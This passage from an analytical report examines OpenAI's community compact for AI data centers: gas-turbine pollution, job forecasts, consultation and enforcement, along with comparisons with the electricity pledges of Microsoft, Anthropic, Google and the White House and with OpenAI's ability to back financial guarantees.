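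The promise doesn't clearly cover construction, which can last for years, because the studies aren't due until operations begin. NRDC reports that Port Washington residents complained of construction lights at the Vantage site shining into their homes 24 hours a day. In Abilene, Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* describes clouds of dust reaching Omaira Garcia's small ranch next to the campus. Limits on working hours, lighting and dust would address these complaints more directly than a noise study.

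### Gas turbines and air pollution

A campus with its own gas plant spares other electricity customers much of the cost of serving it, but exposes its neighbors to the exhaust. The objection about air pollution is therefore harder to resolve than the one about water, because a developer can satisfy other customers in a way that makes things worse for neighbors. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, found that a growing number of data center companies were announcing dedicated power plants, many of them fueled by gas. In Texas alone, developers plan more than 80 gigawatts of new gas plants, and roughly half of that capacity would serve only data centers, according to Floodlight's *How the AI boom is powered by legal loopholes and secret deals*.

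The Abilene campus has ten gas turbines, which Garcia can see from inside her home. "We're trapped here," she told Floodlight. The site's developers want to expand the plant enough to power more than a million homes. At that size it would emit as much greenhouse gas each year as nearly two million cars, the Texas Tribune reports. Such estimates often assume that the turbines run at full power all year, so actual emissions could be lower.

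The campus started with a minor air permit, which requires little or no public notice and is more often used by dry cleaners and auto body shops. Dozens of Texas data centers have these permits. Floodlight found, in an investigation republished by the Texas Tribune, that several data centers got one first and later asked for a huge expansion. Watchdog groups say this strategy limits public input and makes a project hard to stop.

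Developers are planning far larger plants. Fermi America, which has no connection to OpenAI's compact, plans a data center complex near Amarillo with 141 turbines. The turbines could emit 40 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, along with nearly 10,000 tons of soot, nitrogen oxides and other harmful pollutants, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Wave of gas plants for data centers threatens communities with pollution costs*.

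The Environmental Integrity Project wants data centers to run on solar and wind power with plenty of batteries. It argues that if developers do build gas plants, regulators should at least require efficient ones. A simple-cycle turbine releases its hot exhaust into the air, while a combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam and generate more electricity. If a simple-cycle plant converts 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity and a combined-cycle plant converts 60%, the combined-cycle plant needs a third less gas for the same output. But the steam has to be cooled, so a combined-cycle plant can use more water unless its owner pays for air cooling.

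OpenAI's announced commitments include neither of these standards. They don't restrict on-site gas turbines or backup generators, and they don't require the company to publish emissions. A report of a campus's electricity use wouldn't show how much was generated from gas on site. For people in Garcia's position, hourly readings of nitrogen oxides at the fence would be more useful than the water figures OpenAI has promised. The compact doesn't apply in Abilene, but the announced commitments wouldn't prevent a similar plant at a campus it does cover.

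### How many jobs does a campus create?

OpenAI, which needs local support for the project, forecasts that the Pike County campus will create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 long-term jobs. For 8 gigawatts of computers, that is about 4,400 construction jobs and 310 long-term jobs per gigawatt.

The forecast of construction jobs is high compared with OpenAI's earlier estimate. OpenAI (2024) estimated that a 5-gigawatt campus would need 14,000 construction workers, or 2,800 per gigawatt, and $100 billion of investment, or $20 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the Pike County campus would cost $160 billion and create about 16 permanent jobs per billion dollars.

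The two construction estimates may not count the same thing. "Construction jobs" can mean everyone who works on a project, the number on site at the busiest time, or the total years of work. If each of the 35,000 jobs lasted one year, the site would employ an average of about 5,800 people at a time. Pike County has only about 27,000 residents, so many of the workers would have to come from elsewhere and would need housing. NRDC reports a worsening housing crisis in Abilene, where residents say the local economy can't keep up with the demands of the campus. The announced commitments don't mention housing, though OpenAI lists it among the possible uses of its community money in Georgia and Ohio.

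The permanent jobs could still matter a lot in such a small county. If they paid an average of $80,000, they would bring in $200 million a year in wages, more than twice the $92 million a year that SB Energy would pay in place of property tax if all 17 planned buildings opened. The benefit would be much smaller if most workers commuted from Columbus or other counties, so OpenAI's promised annual hiring reports should include where workers live.

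OpenAI says only that Project Camellia in Georgia will create "thousands of construction and permanent on-site jobs", without saying how many would be permanent. At Pike County's ratio of permanent jobs to power, the 3.2-gigawatt campus would support between 800 and 1,000 permanent jobs, depending on whether the ratio uses the power of the computers or of the whole site. OpenAI also says the campus will bring more durable employment and much less traffic than a warehouse project on the same land. Both claims may be true, but one likely reason for the lighter traffic is that fewer people would work there.

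The Abilene campus is already operating, so it should offer better evidence than any forecast. So far OpenAI has said that the campus supports "thousands of jobs", which could include workers still building it.

### Do hardware upgrades create lasting work?

OpenAI answers the complaint about permanent jobs by saying that hardware upgrades every three to five years will keep skilled people in work. A rough calculation suggests that the upgrades would provide a modest amount of work. OpenAI's 2024 estimate of two million AI chips for a 5-gigawatt campus implies 400,000 per gigawatt. If each rack holds 72 chips, a one-gigawatt campus has about 5,600 racks. Replacing them all over four years means replacing about 1,400 a year.

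| Work per rack | Hours a year | Full-time jobs per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 140,000 | 70 |
| 500 hours | 700,000 | 350 |

The higher figure would roughly double the permanent workforce OpenAI forecasts per gigawatt, unless the forecast already includes upgrade crews. New computers may also need different wiring and cooling, which would give electricians and pipefitters more work than the table includes. But most of the money goes to chips made elsewhere, and manufacturers can deliver racks already assembled.

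The timing of hardware replacement affects who gets the work. A campus that replaces a few racks every week can employ local technicians all year. One that replaces a whole building at once might bring in a traveling crew for a few months and then not need one again for three years. Large training systems work best with matching chips, which favors replacing them all at once.

OpenAI has a good reason to keep upgrading its sites, because a large grid connection is hard to replace. But it has not promised a specific number of upgrade jobs. If its annual hiring reports counted upgrade workers separately and listed the length of their contracts, they would show within a few years whether upgrades provide lasting work.

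### When is consultation early enough?

OpenAI promises to involve residents "early enough to ensure their input shapes project plans", but sets no date. In Georgia, it met state and local officials, community leaders and schools before it invited the general public to an open house. By then it had chosen the site and was contracting for the power. Residents could still comment on the design and the community fund, but not on whether to build the campus there.

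Early meetings would also help less if a developer described only the first phase. A resident of Abilene who accepted the original project might not have accepted one of the largest fossil fuel power plants in Texas. Consultation would be much more useful with a promise to disclose the full planned size, including any on-site power plant, at the first public meeting.

Even an open meeting may not bring out every objection. Kendra Seawright of the Panhandle 1st Coalition, a community group, says people who work for large employers near Amarillo fear losing their jobs if they publicly oppose the Fermi project. Accepting anonymous comments, or hiring someone independent to collect them, would help.

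OpenAI's promise gives residents no veto, so they can refuse a campus only if local law lets them. Texas counties generally have no zoning powers, which means there may be no local vote on a campus outside city limits. OpenAI could still agree not to build without the approval of an elected local body.

Building on the site of a former uranium plant or in an existing industrial park spares more farmland than building on a new rural site, but the announced commitments include no preference for reused sites over new ones.

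### Would these terms satisfy the critics?

Some critics oppose the data centers themselves, so no local compact could satisfy them. Food & Water Watch wants a nationwide moratorium on new AI data centers, citing water, pollution, farmland and noise among its reasons. The group dismissed an earlier set of OpenAI proposals as "insincere platitudes" in *OpenAI Releases Policy Guide to “Keep People First”*. It would presumably object to the compact too, since OpenAI still plans to build.

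The NAACP, the civil rights organization, has drafted a model agreement for developers to sign. It asks for local residents to fill at least 40% to 50% of jobs, with locally prevailing wages, funded apprenticeships that lead to permanent jobs, and a promise not to oppose unions. It also calls for independent annual audits and escalating penalties for violations. OpenAI commits to report on hiring and apprenticeships but sets no targets.

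Some of the NAACP's targets would be hard to meet in a rural county. Filling 40 percent of the construction jobs at the Pike County campus locally would take 14,000 workers, more than half the county's population, so "local" would have to include most of southern Ohio. Filling 40 percent of the permanent jobs would take 1,000 workers, which is more realistic if training starts well before the campus opens.

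Construction unions have more to gain from the current plans. The PORTS-Pike campus has a memorandum of understanding with North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of construction unions, and OpenAI says it will work with the alliance's Ohio counterpart on training. Union members would get years of building work even if the campus later employed few people, so the unions' cooperation doesn't show how the campus's neighbors feel about the noise. Business groups such as Georgia's Effingham County Chamber of Commerce also expect work for local contractors, though the chamber gave its support before OpenAI published the compact.

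According to Sataua, Lehane acknowledged on LinkedIn that data centers had become a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control of their futures. Better cooling and quieter fans would do little to ease the worries about corporate power and loss of control. A binding local vote would address the loss of control more directly, but it would let residents reject OpenAI's projects.

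## How does the compact compare with other companies' pledges?

When OpenAI promised in November to pay the full cost of its electricity, it and six other companies had already signed a similar promise at the White House. Microsoft and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had also published their own pledges, and Google announced one for a site in Wyoming on the same day as the compact. OpenAI offers more than these companies on secrecy and on security for cancelled projects. But Anthropic's is the only one of these pledges that commits the company to covering the price increases its demand causes on other people's bills.

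### The White House pledge

President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in the State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on March 4, according to EPA (2026).

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five commitments. Companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" new power supply to meet their new demand, and to pay for all the grid upgrades their data centers require. They promise to negotiate separate rates with utilities and pay for the power and equipment brought online for them, whether or not they use the electricity. They also promise to hire and train local workers, and to offer their backup generators to the grid during shortages where possible.

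OpenAI had therefore accepted the compact's main electricity promise eight months before publishing it. At the signing, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, repeated the January commitment that the company's operations wouldn't "raise electricity bills for local residents", according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

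The March pledge sets a higher standard for OpenAI's power supply than the compact does. A data center that buys power from an existing plant leaves less for everyone else, so the pledge calls for "new or otherwise additive power plants". OpenAI's November commitments include no such requirement.

The March pledge may also cover more of OpenAI's sites. It refers to companies' "data centers" without specifying whether that includes rented ones. This hardly matters at several campuses, because Oracle and Microsoft signed too. Coverage of the Pike County campus is less clear, since SB Energy was not one of the original seven signatories. Trump opened the pledge to utilities, developers and state officials on July 23, and about 200 more utilities and developers were due to join, according to w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers*. The EPA's announcement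 doesn't name them.

Some descriptions of the pledge are stronger than its text. In a proclamation published on the government site govinfo, Trump wrote that the companies "guarantee" that data centers will not increase household electricity costs. The pledge itself commits the companies to "protect American consumers from price hikes" and has no provision for reports, audits or penalties. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* says the companies also promised not to pass grid costs to commercial customers, but the pledge's commitment on grid upgrades mentions only "the ordinary household".

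Amazon and Meta praised the pledge at the signing without adding specific commitments on power. Amazon Web Services' chief executive, Matt Garman, called its terms "an important baseline". SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, went further, saying xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main source for its supercomputer and do the same for every additional data center. She didn't specify the fuel.

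Senator Jon Husted of Ohio said the pledge "solves the problem the people were worried about". Husted lost his seat eight months later, after a campaign in which data centers were a central issue.

### The terms side by side

The last column applies to all seven original signers, including Amazon, Meta and xAI.

| Subject | OpenAI's compact | Microsoft | Anthropic | Google in Wyoming | White House pledge |
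|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing or future sites | Future only | Both | Both | One new site | Mainly new demand |
| Rented capacity | No | No | Yes if a partner builds it for Anthropic; "exploring" options at existing data centers | — | Unclear |
| Grid upgrades | Full cost of infrastructure "needed to serve us" | Pays for transmission and substation improvements | Pays 100% of connection upgrades | Pays for related upgrades | Pays for all required upgrades |
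| New power supply | No separate commitment | Contracts in advance and helps utilities add supply | Will work to match its needs with new supply | Includes a new 702 MW plant | Build, bring or buy it |
| Effect on market prices | No commitment | Promises not to raise prices, no compensation | Will "estimate and cover" it where new supply isn't online | — | Promises to protect consumers, no compensation |
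| Financial assurance | Before major spending | No commitment | No commitment | 20-year payment contract for the new plant | Payment whether or not the company uses the power |
| Public reporting | Water and electricity by site, annual local report | Water by region | General updates | — | No commitment |
| Outside checking | Noise studies | No commitment | Outside experts help estimate price effects | — | No commitment |

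If a company went bankrupt, OpenAI's financial assurance would be more useful than a promise to pay for unused power, provided the assurance was cash or a bank's letter of credit.

### Microsoft's plan

Like OpenAI's compact, Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers data centers that the company owns and operates. It doesn't exclude existing data centers, so it is more useful to people who already live near one.

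Microsoft's main promise is that its data centers won't raise residents' electricity prices. To do this, it says it will ask utilities and commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving it. This is an unusual request from a large customer, and it could help a commission that fears driving away investment. But a rate that covers the cost of serving Microsoft doesn't offset a higher market price for everyone else. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the company would achieve its goals.

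New supply would help. Microsoft has contracted to add 7.9 gigawatts of generation to the grid that covers much of the Midwest, which it says is more than double its current consumption. That comparison could overstate the new supply, because a power plant's rating is its maximum output. If all 7.9 gigawatts came from solar farms that ran at a quarter of their maximum on average, they would average about two gigawatts over the year and produce nothing on a winter night. Gas or nuclear plants would do far more to hold down prices when demand peaks.

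Microsoft is also more specific than OpenAI on water and taxes. It promises to return more water to its water districts than it withdraws from them, and to improve the water efficiency of its own data centers by 40% by 2030. It will publish water use only by region, though, while OpenAI has promised figures for each campus. Microsoft also says it won't ask local governments to reduce their property tax rates for its projects. OpenAI's November commitments include nothing comparable, and in Pike County its landlord is negotiating a 15-year exemption.

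### Google's Wyoming pledge

*Investing in Wyoming's infrastructure, energy and workforce* (Walter, 2026), a post Google published two days after the election, announced a $17 billion investment in the company's first data center in the state. *Google Is Spending $17 Billion on a Wyoming Data Center* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Google will pay for all the power the site uses, and Deutscher adds that it will finance related grid upgrades. The pledge applies only to this site.

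Google's most substantial commitment is a 20-year "take-or-pay" contract with AEP, which requires it to pay for power whether or not it uses it. AEP plans to spend about $4 billion on the plant, near Cheyenne, which will have 702 megawatts of fuel cells that generate electricity from natural gas without burning it. Repaying the $4 billion at 10% a year would cost Google $400 million a year, or about $65 per megawatt-hour at full output, before fuel. Accepting these terms does more to protect other customers than simply paying a monthly bill.

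The fuel cells would supply only about a quarter of the power for the campus, which was planned at 2.7 gigawatts according to earlier reports on its site plan. The rest is due to come from gas-fired generation supplied by Tallgrass Energy and the local utility, Black Hills Energy. Other customers will be better protected if that generation is also new.

The arrangement was not entirely a response to the election. Mishra (2026) described the plant and the 20-year agreement in *AEP to invest $4bn in 702MW fuel cell project for Google* on October 15, almost three weeks before the vote.

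### Paying for other customers' price increases

A data center can raise its neighbors' electricity prices even if it pays its own bill in full. Anthropic addresses this in *Covering electricity price increases*, where it promises to work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover demand-driven price effects from our data centers". It made the pledge on February 11, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026).

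Anthropic's promise applies only where new generation to match its demand isn't online. This limit is reasonable if the new generation produces power when and where the data center needs it. But if Anthropic matched a data center's yearly consumption with a solar farm, the data center would still add to demand on winter evenings, when the farm produces nothing, and could raise capacity prices. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it would count that demand as matched.

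Anthropic is also clearer than OpenAI about shared grid equipment. It will pay for 100% of the upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the shares consumers would otherwise pay. In the earlier example, that wording implies paying the full $200 million a year for upgrades instead of the $110 million average-cost charge. However, Anthropic would pay through higher monthly charges and has made no commitment on collateral, so other customers could have to cover the remaining payments if a data center closed early.

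### How could a company estimate what it owes?

For capacity, an analyst could rerun PJM's auction without the company's data centers, then multiply the change in price by the capacity other customers bought. The result depends heavily on how many data centers the analyst removes at once.

The market monitor estimates that data centers together added $6.3 billion to the cost of PJM's latest auction, yet every company could honestly calculate that its own campus had no effect on the price. The auction reached its price cap and still left the region 6,831 megawatts short. Without any single one-gigawatt campus, the region would still have been short and the price would almost certainly have stayed at the cap.

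Without a cap, the same method can overcharge companies. When supply is tight, removing any one of ten campuses might lower the price by $50, while removing all ten might lower it by $150. If each company paid for a $50 increase, together they would pay for a $500 increase.

It would be fairer to remove all the data centers together and divide the result according to their demand. On the earlier rough estimate, data centers added $4.2 billion to what other customers will pay for capacity in the year starting in June 2028. PJM's forecast for that year includes 21,470 megawatts of data centers:

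$4.2 billion ÷ 21,470 MW = about $196,000 per megawatt

A one-gigawatt campus would owe other customers about $196 million for the year, on top of roughly $119 million for its own capacity. This compensation would be expensive, but well below the $4 billion a year that the campus's computing equipment costs in the earlier example.

The company could fairly ask for deductions if it paid for new power plants, or if its payments toward existing lines lowered other customers' delivery charges. But the $196 million leaves out any increase in energy prices, which an analyst would have to estimate by simulating the market again for every hour of the year. Some of the forecast data centers will also never open, so nobody can collect compensation from them.

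Deciding whom to pay is almost as difficult. A campus in Ohio can raise capacity prices for households in New Jersey because both states are in the same capacity market. AEP Ohio's customers account for only about 6% of PJM's peak demand, so credits on their bills alone would miss most of the people affected. Anthropic would need to work with utilities across the region or with PJM.

Anthropic's announcement contains no formula, amount or payment schedule for compensating customers. Microsoft's plan, OpenAI's compact and the White House pledge don't provide for compensation. If Anthropic does compensate customers, the clearest evidence would be a published calculation and a matching credit on their bills.

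### Have companies kept the earlier pledges?

It is too early to judge most of these pledges, because new power plants take years to build. The evidence so far is mainly contracts and proposed rates. Google's agreement with AEP fits the White House commitment to pay for new supply whether or not the company uses it. Microsoft aimed to put its plan into practice in the first half of 2026 and has supported a special rate for very large customers in Wisconsin. In April, Microsoft's *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026) extended the plan to Ontario and Québec, but the extension doesn't show that the people first covered by the plan have benefited.

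The Trump administration measures progress by participation. The EPA announced in July that the expanded White House pledge would cover 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure doesn't measure whether anyone's bill is lower than it would have been without the pledge.

In PJM, new supply is still falling far behind the growth in data center demand. Companies may have contracted for plants that will open later, so the shortfall doesn't prove that any particular signer has broken its pledge.

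A separate agreement could help. According to the EPA, the White House and the region's governors agreed in January to seek more than $15 billion of new power plants through PJM, which data centers would pay for whether or not they used the power. At the price assumed earlier for peak-demand plants, $15 billion would buy about 10 gigawatts, just under half of the data center demand PJM forecasts for 2028.

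## Who can enforce the compact?

OpenAI wrote and published its national compact alone. No town, utility or residents' group signed it, so the company can change it without anyone's consent. The announced commitments include no penalty for breaking them, no arbiter for disputes and no right for residents to sue. The independent noise studies are the only outside check.

The terms have already moved once, when OpenAI left its January promise about local electricity prices off the November list.

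A local compact could be stronger, but only if another party signs it. Deutscher says OpenAI will use it to publish each project's terms, and OpenAI says the Ohio compact will turn its principles into "specific, public measures". Specific measures are easier to check than principles, but publishing them doesn't create a contract. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, or reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. A town that built a $5 million water main because OpenAI had promised to pay for it might have a claim, but a resident who found the campus louder than expected probably would not.

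### What would make the promises binding?

A utility's tariff has the force of law once the state commission approves it. If OpenAI doesn't pay, the utility can draw on OpenAI's collateral, cut off service or sue. Households can't sue under OpenAI's power contract because they aren't parties to it, but they can complain to the commission, and a state consumer advocate can challenge the rates. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends that regulators require utilities to charge large users for the grid expansion they cause. Such a rule would apply to every developer, whether or not it had made a pledge.

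A development agreement is a contract between a developer and a city or county. The local government usually promises not to change its rules for some years, and in return the developer pays for roads, water lines or other benefits. The local government can sue if the developer breaks the agreement, but neighbors usually can't unless the agreement gives them that right. Local governments often record the agreement against the property so that it also binds later owners. That would matter in Georgia if OpenAI sold its campus to investors and leased it back.

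Zoning and permit conditions work faster than a lawsuit because a local government can enforce them by fining the developer or stopping construction. In many states, a neighbor who suffers particular harm can also sue to enforce them. A county has the most leverage before it approves a project. OpenAI's Georgia project still needs approvals, so Effingham County can ask for firm limits on noise. Most of rural Texas lacks this option because counties there generally can't zone.

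AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* suggests a more drastic condition, a binding clause that lets a city limit or shut off a data center's power during an emergency such as a heat wave. The institute notes that cities may need to coordinate with the utility or the state commission to keep that right. Georgia Power already has a similar right over part of OpenAI's supply, but the county has no say in when the utility uses it.

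Residents can sign their own contract with a developer, called a community benefits agreement. The NAACP's *Community Benefits Agreement Template* sets out an agreement between a developer and a coalition of local groups, with "measurable, enforceable benefits". If the developer breaks it, the coalition can sue without waiting for officials to act. But the coalition would need money for lawyers and engineers, and a developer could choose to negotiate with whichever groups ask for the least.

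Governments that offer tax breaks can include a clawback, which lets them recover the money if the company misses its targets. They can't recover more than the company received, so a clawback gives a town little leverage over a developer that took no incentives.

Consumer protection law is the weakest of these tools. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against deceptive claims, and many states also let consumers sue. But a company that makes a sincere promise and later changes its plans hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, and people living next to a campus may not be OpenAI's customers. A false water figure in an annual report would be easier to challenge than a broken promise to "prioritize" low-water cooling. Once OpenAI lists its shares, investors could sue over false statements that affected the share price, but any damages would go to them, not to electricity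 customers.

| Promise | Suitable instrument | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the full cost of electricity and infrastructure | Tariff, or a service contract that the commission approves | The utility and the commission |
| Protect other customers if a project shrinks or stops | Cash or a letter of credit under the service contract | The utility, without suing first |
| Low-water cooling and noise studies | Permit conditions with numerical limits | The local government and, in some states, neighbors |
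| Publish water and electricity use | Development agreement with reporting dates | The local government |
| Jobs and apprenticeships | Incentive agreement with clawbacks | The government that gave the incentive |
| Invest in local priorities | Community benefits agreement, with the money in escrow | The coalition that signed it |
| No secrecy agreements with officials | Local ordinance that forbids officials to sign them | Usually the local government, sometimes residents |
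| Early consultation | Ordinance that requires a hearing before a permit application | Usually the local government, sometimes residents |

Early consultation most needs a rule in advance, because a court can't give residents back the months when the plans were still open.

A town also has to choose its remedies carefully, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that far exceeds the likely harm. If a noise report were late, a court would probably reject a $10 million charge but enforce one that covered the cost of hiring the town's own acoustic consultant.

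### What happened in Lordstown and Mount Pleasant

Two earlier industrial projects show how much enforcement depends on an agreement's terms. One was in Lordstown, Ohio, which now has a Stargate site, and the other was in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Microsoft has its own data center campus. OpenAI is now involved in both data center projects.

General Motors received more than $60 million in tax credits from Ohio in return for agreeing to keep its car plant in Lordstown open. It closed the plant in 2019, years before the agreements allowed. Because Ohio had a contract to enforce, the state's tax credit authority could require GM in 2020 to repay $28 million, less than half of the credits, and to spend another $12 million on projects in the area.

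In 2017 Wisconsin offered the electronics manufacturer Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a $10 billion factory in Mount Pleasant with as many as 13,000 jobs. Foxconn built far less. The state had tied the credits to hiring and investment, so it refused to pay when the company missed its early targets. In 2021 the two sides agreed to cut the maximum to $80 million in exchange for 1,454 jobs.

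Local governments were more exposed, because they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and water lines before they knew what Foxconn would build. Their development agreement gave them some protection by requiring Foxconn to pay property tax from 2023 on a property value of at least $1.4 billion, whatever it built. Electricity customers had no such guarantee. The regional transmission company planned a line and substation for the factory, which an early estimate put at $140 million, and expected to recover the cost from customers across its territory.

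Microsoft later bought land for its campus that the village had assembled for Foxconn. Mount Pleasant was lucky to find another large taxpayer and electricity user, and a more remote town might not find one.

Wisconsin lost little on the state credits because it paid only for results. Utilities can't wait for results with a data center, because they have to order transformers and build lines before the campus opens. They need security in advance, which makes financial assurance the hardest of OpenAI's promises to keep.

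### How much security would a utility need?

In the earlier example of $1.2 billion in new lines, security on roughly the scale AEP Ohio requires would be worth $480 million, or 40% of the lines' cost to the utility.

New power plants would raise the sum considerably. At the price assumed earlier for plants that serve only the peak, the 2,500 megawatts that Georgia Power would need for OpenAI's campus would cost about $3.7 billion, and plants meant to run all year would cost more. (Georgia Power may already have some of this capacity.)

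OpenAI could ask a bank for a letter of credit covering the full $3.7 billion. If the bank charged 2% a year, the letter would cost about $74 million annually. That is small compared with the nearly $13 billion a year it would cost to own the campus's computers, using the earlier figure of $4 billion per gigawatt. But a bank that doubted OpenAI's finances might demand cash as backing, and OpenAI would then have to set aside billions of dollars that it wants to spend on chips.

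A guarantee from OpenAI itself would cost almost nothing but give customers the least protection, because a bankrupt company can ask a court to let it abandon a contract. If the court agrees, the utility has to claim its losses alongside other creditors.

It also matters which company signs the power contract. In Georgia, for example, an affiliate bought the land for OpenAI. Courts don't normally make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, so if an affiliate with few assets signed the contract, the utility would need a guarantee from OpenAI to reach the parent's money.

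### Can OpenAI stand behind its guarantees?

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, $21 billion more than its revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Revenue has since grown a great deal. In September 2026, *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* (鲍, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, put the leading AI labs' annualized revenue at about $40 billion or more but noted that they were still losing money.

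More recently, a memo from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main goal before a stock market listing in 2027, while reports suggest that sales growth has stalled (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). "Time-discounted" presumably means that money counts for more the sooner it is earned. By that measure, OpenAI would gain much more from a permit that let a campus open a year earlier than from a community fund that pays out over 25 years.

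OpenAI's spending commitments far exceed its revenue. The credit rating agency S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638 billion of future business that Oracle has under contract. That is roughly $319 billion, or almost 25 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. If OpenAI failed, Oracle and its lenders would compete with utilities for whatever money was left.

No major agency appears to have rated OpenAI yet. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported that OpenAI's bankers were pressing for an investment-grade rating in September. According to 鲍, they wanted BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. In late November, the Chinese finance column 用钱之道 (2026) was still discussing what rating OpenAI might get if it sold bonds, in *Anthropic拿垃圾债评级，那OpenAI未来发债会是什么水平*. AIR Platforms, a small start-up, has rated OpenAI below investment grade, according to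 Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu*, but lenders give its opinion much less weight than one from S&P or Moody's.

AEP Ohio's collateral rule would apply to OpenAI even if the company got the BBB- credit rating its bankers want, because that rating is three steps below the utility's minimum. OpenAI would have to post collateral with AEP Ohio or find a sponsor with stronger credit.

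OpenAI could sell new shares to raise cash for a deposit, but the shares themselves are poor security for a utility. It already plans to pay for its Ohio lease partly with money from investors, who valued the company at $852 billion when it filed for a listing in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race*. However, Wallstreetcn reported in July that lenders had cut a SoftBank loan secured on OpenAI stock from $10 billion to $6 billion because they found the company hard to value.

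Partners already guarantee some spending on OpenAI's behalf. Besides Nvidia's backing for the Ohio lease, 用钱之道 reports that Nvidia and the chipmaker Broadcom have guaranteed tens of billions of dollars in loans for chips leased to AI labs, including OpenAI. These guarantees don't pay a utility for unused power lines. In Georgia, the power contract is confidential, so residents can't see whether a partner or a bank guarantees OpenAI's payments.

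Some partners would also make poor guarantors. S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB- in July and named OpenAI as a key risk to its credit, according to Wallstreetcn. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would be left with data centers it couldn't fill just as a utility asked it to pay. Security from a bank with little exposure to AI would be worth more.

### Do voluntary promises still matter?

OpenAI has practical reasons to keep promises that nobody can enforce. It wants to build in many places, and if it broke a promise in one state, its opponents would raise it at hearings in other states. It also deals with the same officials repeatedly. In the letter to Texas's governor, Ruddarraju named the legislature, the utility commission, the grid operator, local governments and utilities as bodies OpenAI would work with.

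In *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, Gioino (2026) compares the compact to the "social license" that mining companies seek, meaning a community's continuing consent. A company earns it by leaving the neighbors better off, or at least no worse off. If it loses that consent, permits stall and lawsuits accumulate, which can delay the project. On the earlier estimate, each month's delay to a one-gigawatt campus wastes about $330 million of computing equipment, roughly four times OpenAI's $80 million community fund in Effingham County.

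This pressure is strongest while OpenAI still needs approvals. Once a campus is running, the town can't easily threaten to delay it, and the company has already spent its money there. Published data would help because residents could show officials elsewhere what had happened. Figures on a campus's electricity use could also be evidence in a rate case. But OpenAI would collect most of these figures itself, so they would be more credible with an independent audit like the one planned in Georgia.

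OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general is a useful comparison. One term gave the foundation that controls OpenAI a year to appoint another director who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI announced the appointment of Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company. The site complains that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are now separate from the company's board, and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

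Even on that unsympathetic account, the agreement got OpenAI to do something specific by a set date. It had a number, a deadline and an official who could enforce it, while most of the compact's promises have none of these. The complaint about intent is also a warning to towns, because a company may do only what a binding agreement requires.

Critics worry more broadly that promises like these give politicians a reason not to pass laws. There is a recent parallel in AI safety. At the White House in September, OpenAI and five other companies signed commitments on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for major AI developers. This shows that a government can accept promises in place of a law, but not that the promises prevented one, since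 the administration might have chosen self-regulation anyway.

A 2026 review published by the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE) found that environmental standards for data centers were moving from voluntary commitments to binding conditions, and that states were tying tax incentives to measurable benefits for host communities and electricity customers. OpenAI also argues that voluntary commitments need support from government rules, EconoTimes reports, which suggests that the company isn't only trying to avoid such rules.

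A company that publishes its own terms first can influence what legislators consider a reasonable starting point. OpenAI's November list doesn't cover air pollution or the higher market prices that other customers pay, and a law modeled on it might omit them too.

### Did the election raise the price of building?

Gioino argues that voters set new conditions for data centers rather than rejecting them, and that OpenAI was the first major AI company to accept those conditions after the votes were counted. (Google announced its Wyoming pledge the same day.) The argument fits Perry and Grove City, where a company can still build if it accepts the terms. In Perry, developers seeking tax breaks must now post financial guarantees and meet noise limits. In Grove City, 55% of voters chose to require a public vote on large projects.

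The election may have raised the price of building for developers as a whole, but it came closer to blocking two projects outright, in Sunbury and Hubbard. Sunbury's voters approved a 25-megawatt limit by 79% to 21% after Amazon proposed a $2 billion campus. Developers can't legally build a campus of that kind there, whatever they offer to pay, unless the city changes its rules. In Hubbard, a ban won 76% of the vote, and the mayor has since said that a proposed 300-megawatt project is dead.

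OpenAI has also agreed to pay only a modest amount so far. Its $80 million for Effingham County is about 0.3% of the $30 billion it plans to spend on the campus. It offered that money in July, more than three months before the election. Full financial assurance could cost about $74 million every year, if a bank charged 2% on $3.7 billion. A county negotiating with OpenAI might get more for its electricity customers by asking to see the letter of credit than by asking for a larger community fund.

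## What does the policy blueprint ask governments to do?

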